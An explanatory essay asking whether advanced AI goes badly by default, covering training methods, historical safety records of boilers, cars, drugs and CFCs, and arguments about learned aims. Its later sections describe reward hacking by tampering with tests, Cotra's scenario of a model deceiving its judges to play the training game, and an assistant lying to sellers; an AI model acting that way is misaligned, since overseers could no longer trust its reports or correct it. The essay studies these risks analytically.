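# Does AI go badly by default, and how much effort goes into making it safe?

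## What does it mean to say that AI goes badly by default?

AI safety is the field of research on preventing artificial intelligence from causing harm. It covers chatbots that repeat prejudices as well as hypothetical future systems that people could no longer switch off. Those who want the field to grow usually argue that advanced AI will turn out badly unless people deliberately make it safe, and that hardly anyone is working on that, so more people should.

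Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was making both points by early 2014. According to *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), the charity evaluator GiveWell's notes of a talk with him, the economic incentives to improve AI were immense and there was little research on the risks. The notes also describe the expected effects of AI as "likely positive on balance", with a very wide spread around that expectation. So the argument can hold even if the expected effects are positive, as long as the chance of a terrible result is large enough.

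Later that year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which has a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) sets out the book's reasoning premise by premise. In this reconstruction, the thesis is quite hedged. Existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which machines improve their own design), and the explosion itself is only a serious possibility. Two of the premises are that a superintelligence could control every resource on Earth, including people, and that high intelligence does not determine an agent's goals.

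Russell's best-known contribution is a comparison with bridge builders. On a lecture slide in *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) wrote that a civil engineer says "I design bridges" and sees no need to add "that don't fall down". Designing a bridge already means designing one that stays up, and Russell wanted AI researchers to think of their own work that way. The phrasing that people now quote most exactly comes from Holden Karnofsky, a writer and grantmaker. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (Karnofsky, 2022) argues that if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough systems, disaster is likely "by default (in the absence of specific countermeasures)".

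### The premise that usually goes unstated

The claim that AI will go badly does not by itself justify more effort to make it safe, because a great deal of effort may already be going in. Nor is it enough to show that the current effort is small, since the danger may be too small to need more. Even if the danger is large and neglected, more effort is justified only if it could make a difference.

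Let *p(e)* be the probability of disaster when the world puts effort *e* into safety. The premise about the outcome is that *p* is high, and the premise about effort is that today's *e* is low. But the conclusion depends on how far *p* would fall if *e* rose a little, and whether that fall would be worth the extra effort. A low *e* is some evidence that *p* would fall a lot, since people tend to do the easy and useful things first, but it is not much evidence if nobody knows which things are useful.

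Safety work could even make the outcome worse. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) illustrates this with a climber who is certain to fall. Chalk for her hands would let her get higher first. If falling from higher up is worse, giving her chalk raises the expected harm, and it would be better to let her slip early and break a few bones. Similarly, safety work could keep AI systems reliable just long enough for people to build and trust much more dangerous ones.

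The reasoning is valid, but it depends on the fall being certain. If a low fall does 2 units of harm and a high fall does 10, chalk adds 8 units when she is certain to fall either way. But if chalk brings her chance of falling below one in five, the expected harm with chalk drops below 2 and she should have it. The paper also concedes in a footnote that above a fatal height, extra height makes no difference, which weakens the case against chalk for anyone who thinks AI developers will reach the fatal height regardless. The argument is still a useful warning that "safety effort helps" is a claim about particular kinds of work and needs defending.

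One can also rely mostly on this premise and hardly at all on predictions of doom. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has criticised the classic arguments for AI risk at length. Yet according to the summary of his 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he still ranks the area well above most others to work in, because it is very neglected and there are at least plausible ways to help.

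### How developers make a model, and where safety work comes in

What "no safety work" would look like depends on how AI systems are built. A current language model starts as a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and a very large collection of text. In pretraining, a program shows the network a passage and has it assign a probability to every possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After a huge number of repetitions, the network can continue almost any text in the same style, whether it is a recipe or a ransom note. This stage favours helpful continuations over harmful ones only to the extent that the text does.

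Developers then fine-tune the network, first by training it further on examples of good answers and then, usually, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Karnofsky describes this process as trial and error, in which the system tries something, gets information on how well it did, and adjusts. The scores may come from human judges, from another model standing in for them, or from an automatic check, such as whether software runs. Human scoring is practical because people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one (Harding and Kirk-Giannini 2025, *What Is AI Safety?*). The developers end up with a system that performs well, but they only partly understand why.

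Developers and researchers can work on safety at each of these points. Before pretraining, developers can filter out hateful text or instructions that would help someone do serious damage. During fine-tuning, they can include examples of declining a dangerous request and give low scores to harmful answers. Once the model exists, evaluators can test whether it will produce hate speech or directions for making a dangerous chemical, and "red teams" can pose as malicious users and try to make it misbehave. Interpretability researchers examine the network's internal computations to look for problems that its behaviour doesn't show. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also describe work for a time when models become more capable than the people who supervise them. One proposal is debate, in which a second system (often a copy of the first) attacks an answer, the first defends it, and a human who couldn't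 have judged the answer alone judges the exchange.

AI safety is usually contrasted with capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish them by purpose, counting a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. That definition is sensible, but purpose is hard to see from outside, and the most important technique, fine-tuning on human feedback, can count as either kind of work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list it among the methods for reducing harm. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, treats "human feedback on diverse tasks" as the most straightforward way to build transformative AI, and she expects this path to end in an AI takeover if developers add nothing to it.

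Neither classification seems wrong to critics or enthusiasts of the method, since feedback makes a model both less likely to insult its users and much more useful, and a company with no interest in safety would pay for it anyway. But the choice affects any estimate of how much effort goes into safety. The same problem arises with Russell's bridge builders. Few of them would call themselves bridge-safety researchers, so counting the people with that title would badly understate how much work goes into keeping bridges up.

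### By default, if nobody does what?

"By default" means "unless somebody does something", but writers differ over what that something is. The default may be that nobody does any safety work. It may be that companies do only the safety work that customers, courts and their own reputations push them to do, which would happen even without a dedicated safety field. Or it may be the present course, with all of today's dedicated safety research continuing.

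Suppose a user asks a chatbot which cleaning products she can combine to remove a stubborn stain. A model fresh from pretraining continues the text much as an internet forum might, sometimes with good advice and sometimes with a confident recommendation to mix bleach with an acid, which releases chlorine gas. So if "by default" means with no safety work at all, chatbots do give dangerous advice by default. If it means on the present course, they don't, at least for a question this ordinary, because developers have trained and tested their models on such requests and a leading chatbot will almost always warn her. A third, intermediate meaning is what a company would do if it had lawyers but no safety staff. It would fix the bleach answer after the first injury, but probably wouldn't look for other dangerous answers before they hurt someone.

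Russell thought this sort of commercial pressure mattered a good deal. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he imagined a domestic robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat. After one or two such incidents, people would stop buying robots, so makers have "a huge economic incentive to get it right". He said he did not know whether values good enough for a household robot would still be good enough in a far more intelligent system.

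Market pressure corrects faults that embarrass the seller early much better than faults that are profitable until late. Karnofsky imagines an AI assistant with a web browser and limited access to its user's bank account, told to buy a great television at a great price. Lying to a seller by email or exploiting a security hole could help it do so. He grants that AI companies would probably notice and stop this, but he worries that they would stop only what they could detect, while training went on rewarding whatever they missed. In setting out the case it goes on to dispute, AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of an advanced AI whose sole objective is to maximise a company's revenue. The company might do very well for a time, until the system had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that plainly hurt everyone else.

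Karnofsky's assumption falls between no safety work at all and only the safety work that commercial pressure produces. In his scenario, AI companies race ahead "without specific attempts to prevent the problems" he describes, though they can still fix visible defects. He intends to relax this simplification later, after using it to examine where AI development is heading before asking where it will end up. His conclusion depends on this assumption, so it is not an unconditional forecast.

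*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, forecasts that human extinction is "the default outcome" if governments do not step in to halt development. This default includes existing safety research, which MIRI expects to fail. "Default" can also mean what would happen with no safety work. An experiment that removes a model's safety training and finds that it behaves worse is direct evidence about the default in this second sense. It is weak evidence about MIRI's claim, which concerns whether such training will still work in systems far more capable than the ones in the experiment. Claims about the present course also need a date, because it included very little research on AI risk in 2014 and includes a good deal more now.

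"Default" can also refer to the burden of proof. The 2023 forum post *P(doom|AGI) is high* argues that doom is the default outcome of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people in every area. The post names four unsolved problems and argues that failure on any one would be enough for disaster: specifying the right goals, getting a system to adopt them, preventing misuse, and coordinating among rival developers. In the comments, the post's author complained that people with low estimates take for granted that "we're fine by default (why?)". A critic replied that arguments like the post's mostly assume a "mainline model of doom" without arguing for it.

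The dispute matters because it greatly changes the estimated probability of disaster. With four independent problems that each have a 50% chance of going wrong, that probability is about 6% if all four must go wrong and about 94% if one is enough. The critic seems right on the narrow point, since the post needed to show that failure on any one problem would lead to doom even if the others went well, and it didn't. But this doesn't make the low estimates any better supported, and calling an outcome the default isn't a reason to expect it.

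### How bad is "badly"?

The outcomes that people have in mind differ at least as much as the baselines. The least severe are ordinary accidents and misuse, such as the bleach answer, a biased hiring tool, leaked private data and fraud. Large-scale disasters are more severe, and the survey by Harding and Kirk-Giannini mentions AI-enabled bioterrorism, cyberterrorism and autonomous warfare. The most severe outcomes are irreversible. They are human extinction and a permanent loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports Russell's warning that technology companies are gambling with the survival of the species, so his concern now includes extinction.

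Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field has been wrong to reserve the word "safety" for future catastrophes, and that work on bias or privacy should count equally as safety work. That is a useful way to organise research, but testing the claim about defaults requires keeping the levels of harm separate, because the evidence for them is so unequal. AI is close to certain to cause some ordinary accidents on any of the baselines, including the present course. AI has never caused an extinction, so the case for that risk rests on theory and on extrapolation from weaker systems. A long list of chatbot mishaps can make the extreme claim seem better supported than it is. Equally, a chatbot's good behaviour is poor evidence that a much more powerful system would stay under control.

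Even a single text can use "doom" at more than one level. *P(doom|AGI) is high* mostly uses the word to mean that everyone dies, but offers sceptical readers an alternative definition, a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity and ends civilisation as we know it. People who give probabilities for "doom" may therefore be estimating different outcomes.

People could also lose control without an attack. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes a danger that remains after humanity has got through the initial one. AI systems would by then be more capable and competitive than people in essentially every domain, by a widening margin, and people would somehow still have to keep effective control of the future. They could lose it by handing over one decision after another to systems that decide better or more cheaply. Alignment, in the sense of getting an AI system to pursue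 the aims its developers or users intend, would not obviously prevent this, since somebody might have intended each handover.

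## Did earlier technologies become safe only through deliberate effort?

Steam boilers, cars and airliners all killed far more people per unit of use when they were new than they do now. Optimists about AI sometimes take this as a sign that technologies become safe as they mature, and pessimists reply that they became safe only because people worked hard at it. Both can be right, depending on which efforts we imagine removing. Boilers would have kept exploding if nobody had worked on the problem. But mechanics and owners had their own reasons to want boilers that lasted, and how much safer they would have made boilers without insurers, courts and inspectors is a separate question.

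### Steam boilers

A boiler explodes when the steam pressure exceeds what its walls can bear, often because corrosion or overheating has weakened the metal. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) calculates how often these explosions killed people on riverboats in the American West. Annual deaths per million person-miles (counting passengers and crew) averaged about 0.24 for 1825 to 1829, 0.10 for 1847 to 1851 and 0.03 for 1856 to 1860. The rate fell from 1.15 in 1830 to 0.04 in 1860, but 1830 was exceptionally bad, so the averages give a fairer picture.

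So the rate had more than halved before Congress passed its first effective safety law in 1852. An 1838 law had required two inspections a year, but it gave inspectors no criteria, and their only income was the $5 the boat's owner paid for each inspection. Langlois and colleagues detected no effect from that law. Under the 1852 law, the government paid the inspectors, who had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure.

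To separate the second law's effect from the existing trend, Langlois and colleagues projected that trend forward. The projected rate for 1853 was 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles, and the actual rate was 0.0022. By 1860 the projected rate had fallen to 0.0037, while the actual rate was still 0.0022. If the projection is right, the law made travel much safer at once, but the old trend would have closed most of the gap within a decade. Better gauges and pumps, which spread just before the law passed, may also account for some of the improvement.

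That trend still took effort. Early boats drove their water pumps from the main shaft, so when a boat docked, the pumps stopped while the fires kept burning and the water level in the boiler sank. The "doctor pump" fixed this by running independently of the shaft. After about 60 people died on the *Helen McGregor* in 1830, the US Treasury also paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boiler explosions, in what historians regard as the first federal grant for scientific research. The institute's team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including the idea that water in a boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. Langlois and colleagues suggest that such research may have mattered more than regulation, but they didn't test this statistically, and the institute's report was slow to reach the people who ran the boats.

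Britain left the safety of factory boilers almost entirely to their owners, and deaths from explosions rose. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* gives 3 recorded deaths in the first decade of the century, 209 in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s. The early records are incomplete and steam power was spreading fast, but from about 1840 deaths rose faster than horsepower. Owners had little to fear from the law, because coroners' juries almost always called an explosion an accident, and an injured worker who sued would lose if a fellow worker's negligence had caused the injury.

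The first organised response in Britain was private. In 1855 Manchester manufacturers formed an association to inspect one another's boilers, partly, as its founder William Fairbairn admitted, to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". The association lost nothing if a boiler it had passed blew up. From 1859 dissatisfied customers could instead buy inspection and insurance together from companies that could lose money if they inspected carelessly. But insurers had little incentive to inspect well when the policy was small. Bartrip describes owners who took out token cover, perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection, and insurers who sometimes didn't inspect at all because they had so little at stake.

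American insurers took up the same model in 1866. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* reports that they came to spend about half of all premium income on inspection, and that in 1915 alone inspectors found 178,992 defects, 22,077 of them dangerous. But private inspection missed many of the worst boilers. An account preserved by Maritime History of the Great Lakes counts 157 explosions in cities and towns between 1886 and 1896, and 1,985 in country districts, which had much less steam power. Legislators kept rejecting inspection bills to spare the owners of portable farm boilers, though these boilers were among those most in need of inspection.

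In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state adopted construction rules, and in 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a general boiler code, over the objections of some manufacturers and railway managers, as ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* recounts. The long-run improvement was large but took more than a century. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported 259 deaths and 555 injuries in the United States in 1880. The 1996 figures in National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) work out at about 77 injuries in the whole of North America. Craft and research account for much of the early progress. Insurers extended it to owners who would pay, and the remaining owners had to be compelled.

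### Cars and airliners

US road deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles peaked at 45.33 in 1909, then fell to 21.02 in 1923, 5.50 in 1966 and 1.19 in 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). At the 1966 rate, the driving Americans did in 2024 would have killed about 181,000 people instead of 39,254.

In 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. The death rate had already fallen by almost three-quarters since 1923, or about 3.1% a year, but the decline had slowed before the law and clearly sped up after it. The rate fell by an average of only 1.7% a year between 1950 and 1966, and it was higher in 1966 than in 1961. From 1966 to 1992 it fell by 4.3% a year. Choosing those years makes the law look somewhat better, and better roads and hospitals helped throughout. From 1966 to 2024 the rate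 fell by about 2.6% a year, which is slower than the average since 1923 but faster than in the 16 years before the law.

Part of the explanation is probably that buyers can judge some safety features but not others. Drivers can feel the difference that better brakes make, so carmakers could charge for them. A test drive doesn't show whether the steering column will impale the driver in a crash. Regulators could require safer columns and seat belts in every new car, and from the 1980s American states also required people to wear the belts.

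The improvement hasn't continued by itself, either. Federal Highway Administration figures show a low of 1.08 in 2014 and a rise to 1.38 in 2021, more than fifty years after the safety law. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* gives the latest estimate, 1.12 for the first half of 2026. The council's count is usually a little higher than the official one.

Airliners became safer faster than cars did. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Airlines had strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes, which destroy an expensive aircraft, kill its crew and frighten off other airlines' customers. The young American industry doubted that the public would fly without federal regulation, so it asked for regulation and got it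 in 1926.

Manufacturers with that motive learned from accident investigations how to make planes safer. After two Comet jets broke up in the air in 1954, British investigators put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked. The test showed that repeated flights fatigued the cabin, and every later manufacturer could design for it. Since 1976 American pilots have also been able to report their mistakes confidentially, so the industry can learn from errors that hurt nobody. Market pressure and regulation both encouraged safety, and it's hard to say how much each achieved alone. But commercial motives clearly weren't enough to make Boeing's 737 MAX safe. Two of them crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after regulators had left much of the safety checking to Boeing.

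### Medicines, leaded petrol and CFCs

Patients know even less about the safety of a new drug than drivers know about the safety of a car. From 1957 the German company Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies before Grünenthal withdrew it in late 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had declined to approve it because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. The usual count of American victims is 17, including some whose mothers took samples that the company seeking FDA approval had given to doctors.

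This is an unusually clean comparison. The same drug was available in the same years, and companies on both sides of the Atlantic wanted to sell it, so the regulator made most of the difference. But Kelsey's powers came from an earlier disaster. In 1937, a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid killed more than 100 Americans, and Congress responded by requiring evidence of safety before a drug could be sold. After thalidomide, the 1962 drug law also required evidence that a drug works, and it ended the rule that let a drug go on sale if the agency didn't object in time.

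Caution also had a downside. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably more effective. His critics attributed some of the drop to a shortage of easy discoveries. Neither explanation is easy to test, because nobody can identify the patients who died for lack of a drug that no company developed.

Unlike thalidomide, which harmed the families of people who had taken it, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) harmed people whether or not they had bought them. Economists call harm to people outside a sale an externality, and sellers have almost no market incentive to reduce it. American companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. Scientists warned about it as early as 1925, after workers who made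 the additive had died of lead poisoning, but regulators only began to remove it in the 1970s. The average blood lead level of young American children then fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to less than 1 in the 2010s. The removal of lead from paint and food cans also contributed to the fall.

Governments acted faster on CFCs than on lead. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that the gases would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. They had worked out the danger from theory, before anyone could point to a victim. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production. That was 13 years after the warning, compared with about half a century for lead. The invention of affordable substitutes for CFCs made agreement much easier. The Collaborative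 on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that the agreement prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract, though those figures come from a model of what would have happened without it.

### How often do warnings turn out to be wrong?

Lead has a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, two volumes of case studies published in 2001 and 2013. The first volume covered 14 cases, including asbestos and the collapse of fisheries, and drew 12 lessons. In nearly all the cases in both volumes, somebody gave an early warning, the authorities did little, and the harm turned out to be real.

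This is flawed evidence about technology in general because the editors chose hazards already known to be serious. The warnings about them were bound to look wise, so the cases can't show how often such warnings prove right. The agency knew about this gap and had asked industry for examples of needless precaution, but according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, it found none strong enough to include in the first volume. The millennium bug was one candidate for later study.

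For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms (*The precautionary principle and false alarms*). About a third turned out to be real risks, and the science was still unsettled for another third. They confirmed only four as false alarms: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. The response to the swine flu scare itself led to some deaths.

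Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Their study discredits many of the critics' examples, but I wouldn't apply that conclusion to AI.

Their definition counts a false alarm only if regulators acted and later evidence gives at least 67% confidence that there was no risk. It therefore leaves out scares that didn't lead to regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, and rules that cost far too much for the small but real risk they reduced. Past regulators were mostly slow to act. If they had acted on every early warning, they would surely have produced more than four false alarms.

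Genetic engineering is a better-known example of danger that didn't materialise. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, fearing that the experiments might create new diseases. At a conference at Asilomar in California the next year they agreed on safety rules, which the US government soon turned into guidelines. No epidemic followed, even after the authorities relaxed most of the rules within a few years, so the original fears were probably exaggerated. The precaution caused little disruption, delaying some experiments by months.

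Nuclear power may be a case where caution did much more harm. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly through air pollution from the coal plants that replaced them. Opponents of nuclear power answer that its good safety record depends on the same costly precautions its supporters complain about, and that averages understate the risk of a rare disaster. The second point has some force, but the deaths from coal still count, so choosing the older technology was risky too.

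Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, has a view that fits most of these cases. He sees safety as part of progress, along with speed and low cost, and thinks people have to achieve it deliberately. Electric light was brighter than gas and also caused fewer fires, so safety needn't make a technology less useful. Crawford also says that people have usually improved safety only after accidents, and that they need to do more to anticipate dangers as technology grows more powerful. This is persuasive as history, but it is less reassuring about new technologies than it may seem. Drug companies run careful trials today because earlier medicines killed people, and a wholly new kind of product has no such history to prompt testing.

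### When people can't learn from failure

Most of this progress came by trial and error. That worked because people could see when something had gone wrong and work out why, and because enough of them survived with the means and motive to fix it. Several writers have described what happens when one of these conditions is missing.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge observed that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Leaded petrol is an example, since by the 1970s refineries and millions of engines relied on the additive. Collingridge advised favouring technologies that people can correct cheaply after they discover a mistake. The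 dilemma may also be getting worse. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* argues that since 2001 the world has become quicker to adopt technology and slower to respond to complex problems with policy.

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that people could always learn enough from accidents to prevent the next one. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he described systems whose parts interact in ways operators can't foresee and whose steps follow each other too quickly for anyone to intervene. He argued that in such systems small faults will sooner or later combine into a large accident, and that an extra safety device can add a new way for faults to combine. Air travel is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this theory, because it is complicated and fast-moving and has still become very safe. But that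 took many millions of flights and a long series of crashes to study.

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considers failures too destructive for anyone to learn from. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation if they could. By devastation he means anything at least as bad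 as 15% of the world's population dying or global output falling by more than half for over a decade.

A black ball could take several forms. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a few murderous people would be enough to destroy civilization. If striking first with nuclear weapons were safe and advantageous, ordinary governments might do it. Millions of people might also each profit from doing a little damage that added up to ruin, as in a far more severe version of global warming. Bostrom also includes miscalculation. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere alight, and correctly concluded that it couldn't. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a bomb called Castle Bravo would yield about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of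 lithium in it would not contribute. If the atmosphere had been flammable and the earlier physicists had made an equally bad mistake, the 1945 test would have killed everyone.

Bostrom leaves open whether there is a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that there is none. Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence against one than it seems, because only a civilisation that has survived can examine its own record. The remedies he considers, including much more surveillance and stronger global government, would create their own dangers, above all tyranny.

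The historical record offers little reassurance about any technology whose first large failure might be irreversible. Boilers became safe only after a great many failures, including 170 explosions in the United States in 1880 alone. If each of those explosions had carried an independent 1% chance of ending civilisation, civilisation would have had about an 18% chance of surviving that year. Insurance and liability would be little help against such a risk, because there would be no insurers left to pay claims or courts to hear them.

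Smaller failures might still warn of a large one, as a cracked boiler plate can warn of an explosion, if they have the same causes and people respond in time. Otherwise people have to rely on foresight, which has a mixed but respectable record. Molina and Rowland were right about CFCs, Kelsey was right to hold out for better evidence on thalidomide, and the biologists at Asilomar were probably too worried about recombinant DNA. None of this makes it likely that an AI failure would be irreversible. That would take an argument about how AI systems would fail and why people couldn't recover.

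## Would AI systems acquire harmful aims if nobody worked to prevent it?

In the standard account, a very capable AI would fail by competently pursuing the wrong aim. An aim here means an outcome that a system's choices tend to bring about in many different circumstances. A chess program aims at checkmate in this sense, even if it doesn't want anything.

The account starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, criticizes much of the reasoning built on this thesis but accepts the thesis itself as roughly correct. Intelligent people, after all, want very different things, some of them very strange. If the thesis is right, nobody can assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine will work out what is good and then pursue it. But the thesis only covers which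 minds are possible, and how likely each one is depends on how developers make them.

Developers shape a model's aims through training, which can reward only what they can measure. A company that wants reliable software can't score reliability directly, so it checks whether the model's program passes a set of tests. The model gets the same score whether it passes by writing a good program or by tampering with the tests. Researchers call this kind of tampering reward hacking.

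Even perfect scoring of an AI's behaviour would not determine its aim, because many aims can produce the same good behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI give an example in an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI trained to paint your barn red may end up preferring red barns, smooth arm movements, bright colours, or approving looks from you. These preferences all lead to the same behaviour while the barn needs painting and you are standing there, but they lead to different behaviour when the situation changes, for instance when the AI finds an easier way to get approving looks.

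It is hard to dispute that training may produce aims that differ from the intended ones, and that the difference may not show until the system is in a new situation. This doesn't mean the difference will be large or harmful, but pessimists argue that power and resources help with nearly any aim, so a wide range of wrong aims would be dangerous in a powerful enough system. People mainly disagree about which aims training tends to produce.

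### A model that learns what scores well

Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's, gave a detailed answer in 2022. She imagined a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, to do scientific research at a computer. Magma trains Alex in the usual stages on a huge variety of tasks, with most of the scores based on human judgments. Cotra assumed that this method works well enough to transform science and that Magma develops it as far as possible.

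Cotra also assumed a "naive safety effort", in which Magma penalises lying, cheating and cruelty, tests Alex for them, and retrains it whenever it fails a test. But Magma takes no measures aimed specifically at the possibility that Alex might try to seize control. Cotra said she chose these assumptions to make the problem clear, not because she believed them.

By the end of training, Alex understands that it is a model in training and has a good idea of how its judges think. Magma could hardly prevent this, since it wants Alex to be able to do AI research. An honest answer to a factual question scores best unless the judges are mistaken about the facts. In Cotra's example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s, and Alex works out that the Earth goes round the Sun. It would score better by hiding the discovery than by reporting it. Cotra thought it would be very surprising if today's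 judges made no similar errors.

Suppose the judges are wrong about 20 questions in 1,000, and Alex knows the right answer to all 1,000. Alex would score 980 points by answering honestly and 1,000 by giving whatever answers the judges will mark as correct. If Magma hires better judges who make only 5 mistakes, honest answers would score 995, so Alex would still have an incentive to go along with the judges' mistakes. Honest answers can match the 1,000 only if the judges never make a mistake that Alex can recognise.

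Cotra calls the higher-scoring policy "playing the training game", and she argues that ordinary fixes change what this policy involves but don't stop it from scoring highest. If Magma sets traps in which lying only appears to raise the score, Alex scores best by learning to recognise the traps. If Magma asks Alex to explain its answers, Alex scores best if it also writes explanations that the judges like. She expects these fixes to remove nearly all the misconduct that Magma can see, including prejudiced remarks and deleted codebases, so even a company that cared a great deal about safety in general might release Alex without misgivings.

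This could go wrong even if Alex didn't end up caring about its score. Training might leave it with a mix of other drives, any of which would give it a reason to play along while people were in charge. A sincere wish to help people would also give it that reason, and Cotra grants that such a wish is somewhat more likely than a random aim, because helpfulness is rewarded early in training. But a benevolent Alex would have to deceive its judges just as often as a malevolent one to keep its score, so later training would not favour the benevolent version.

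The arithmetic establishes which policy scores highest, but training might not find that policy. Developers stop training long before a model has earned every available point, and a habit of honesty that earns 99.5% of the reward might form early and leave little pressure to replace it. Cotra considers it rash to count on this, because a method powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist would have to be too weak to find the one policy we want it to miss. This reasoning is persuasive if deceit raises the reward often and by a lot, but less so if it rarely does, and how often it does depends partly on how carefully developers do the scoring. Cotra wrote that she wasn't confident of the argument even with all its assumptions granted.

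### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training can produce unintended aims even if the judges make no mistakes. Chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "You Don't Get What You Train For", uses human evolution as its main evidence. Natural selection consistently favoured whichever of our ancestors left the most surviving descendants, but it produced people who like sex, sweet food and the company of friends. Satisfying those tastes used to go along with having descendants, but contraception and artificial sweeteners now let people satisfy them without having descendants.

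The book also stresses that the details would have been hard to predict. Alien scientists who studied our ancestors might have worked out that humans would crave fat, sugar and salt. But they would have had no reason to predict ice cream, since bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that description at least as well. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, similarly, engineers who know exactly how they trained an AI still won't know what it will pursue once it has new options. The two expect its aims to look pointless and alien to us, but not to be malicious.

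Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that natural selection shaped brains far less precisely than training shapes AI. (The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in the answer.) Selection could act on a brain only through the genes, which hold very little information compared with the brain and nothing of what a person learns in a lifetime. AI developers use gradient descent, which directly adjusts every number in the network in many small steps. On this view, natural selection is more like designing a program that will later train a network, and gradient descent is more like upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone thinks it wicked to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

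This objection considerably weakens the ice cream example. But although developers can change a model's numbers directly, they can't directly set its aims, because nobody knows which numbers to change to make a model honest. Gradient descent adjusts all of them based on how the model behaved. Upbringing can also fail, often in ways that become apparent when the child leaves home.

Human evolution also differs from AI development in a way that favours the optimists, because nobody watched over it and corrected it. AI developers are more like dog breeders, who watch their animals, choose the friendly ones and start again when a litter turns out badly. The evolution of humans shows that selecting for one thing can produce a capable mind that pursues another, but a single case can't show how often that happens.

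### Counting the possible aims

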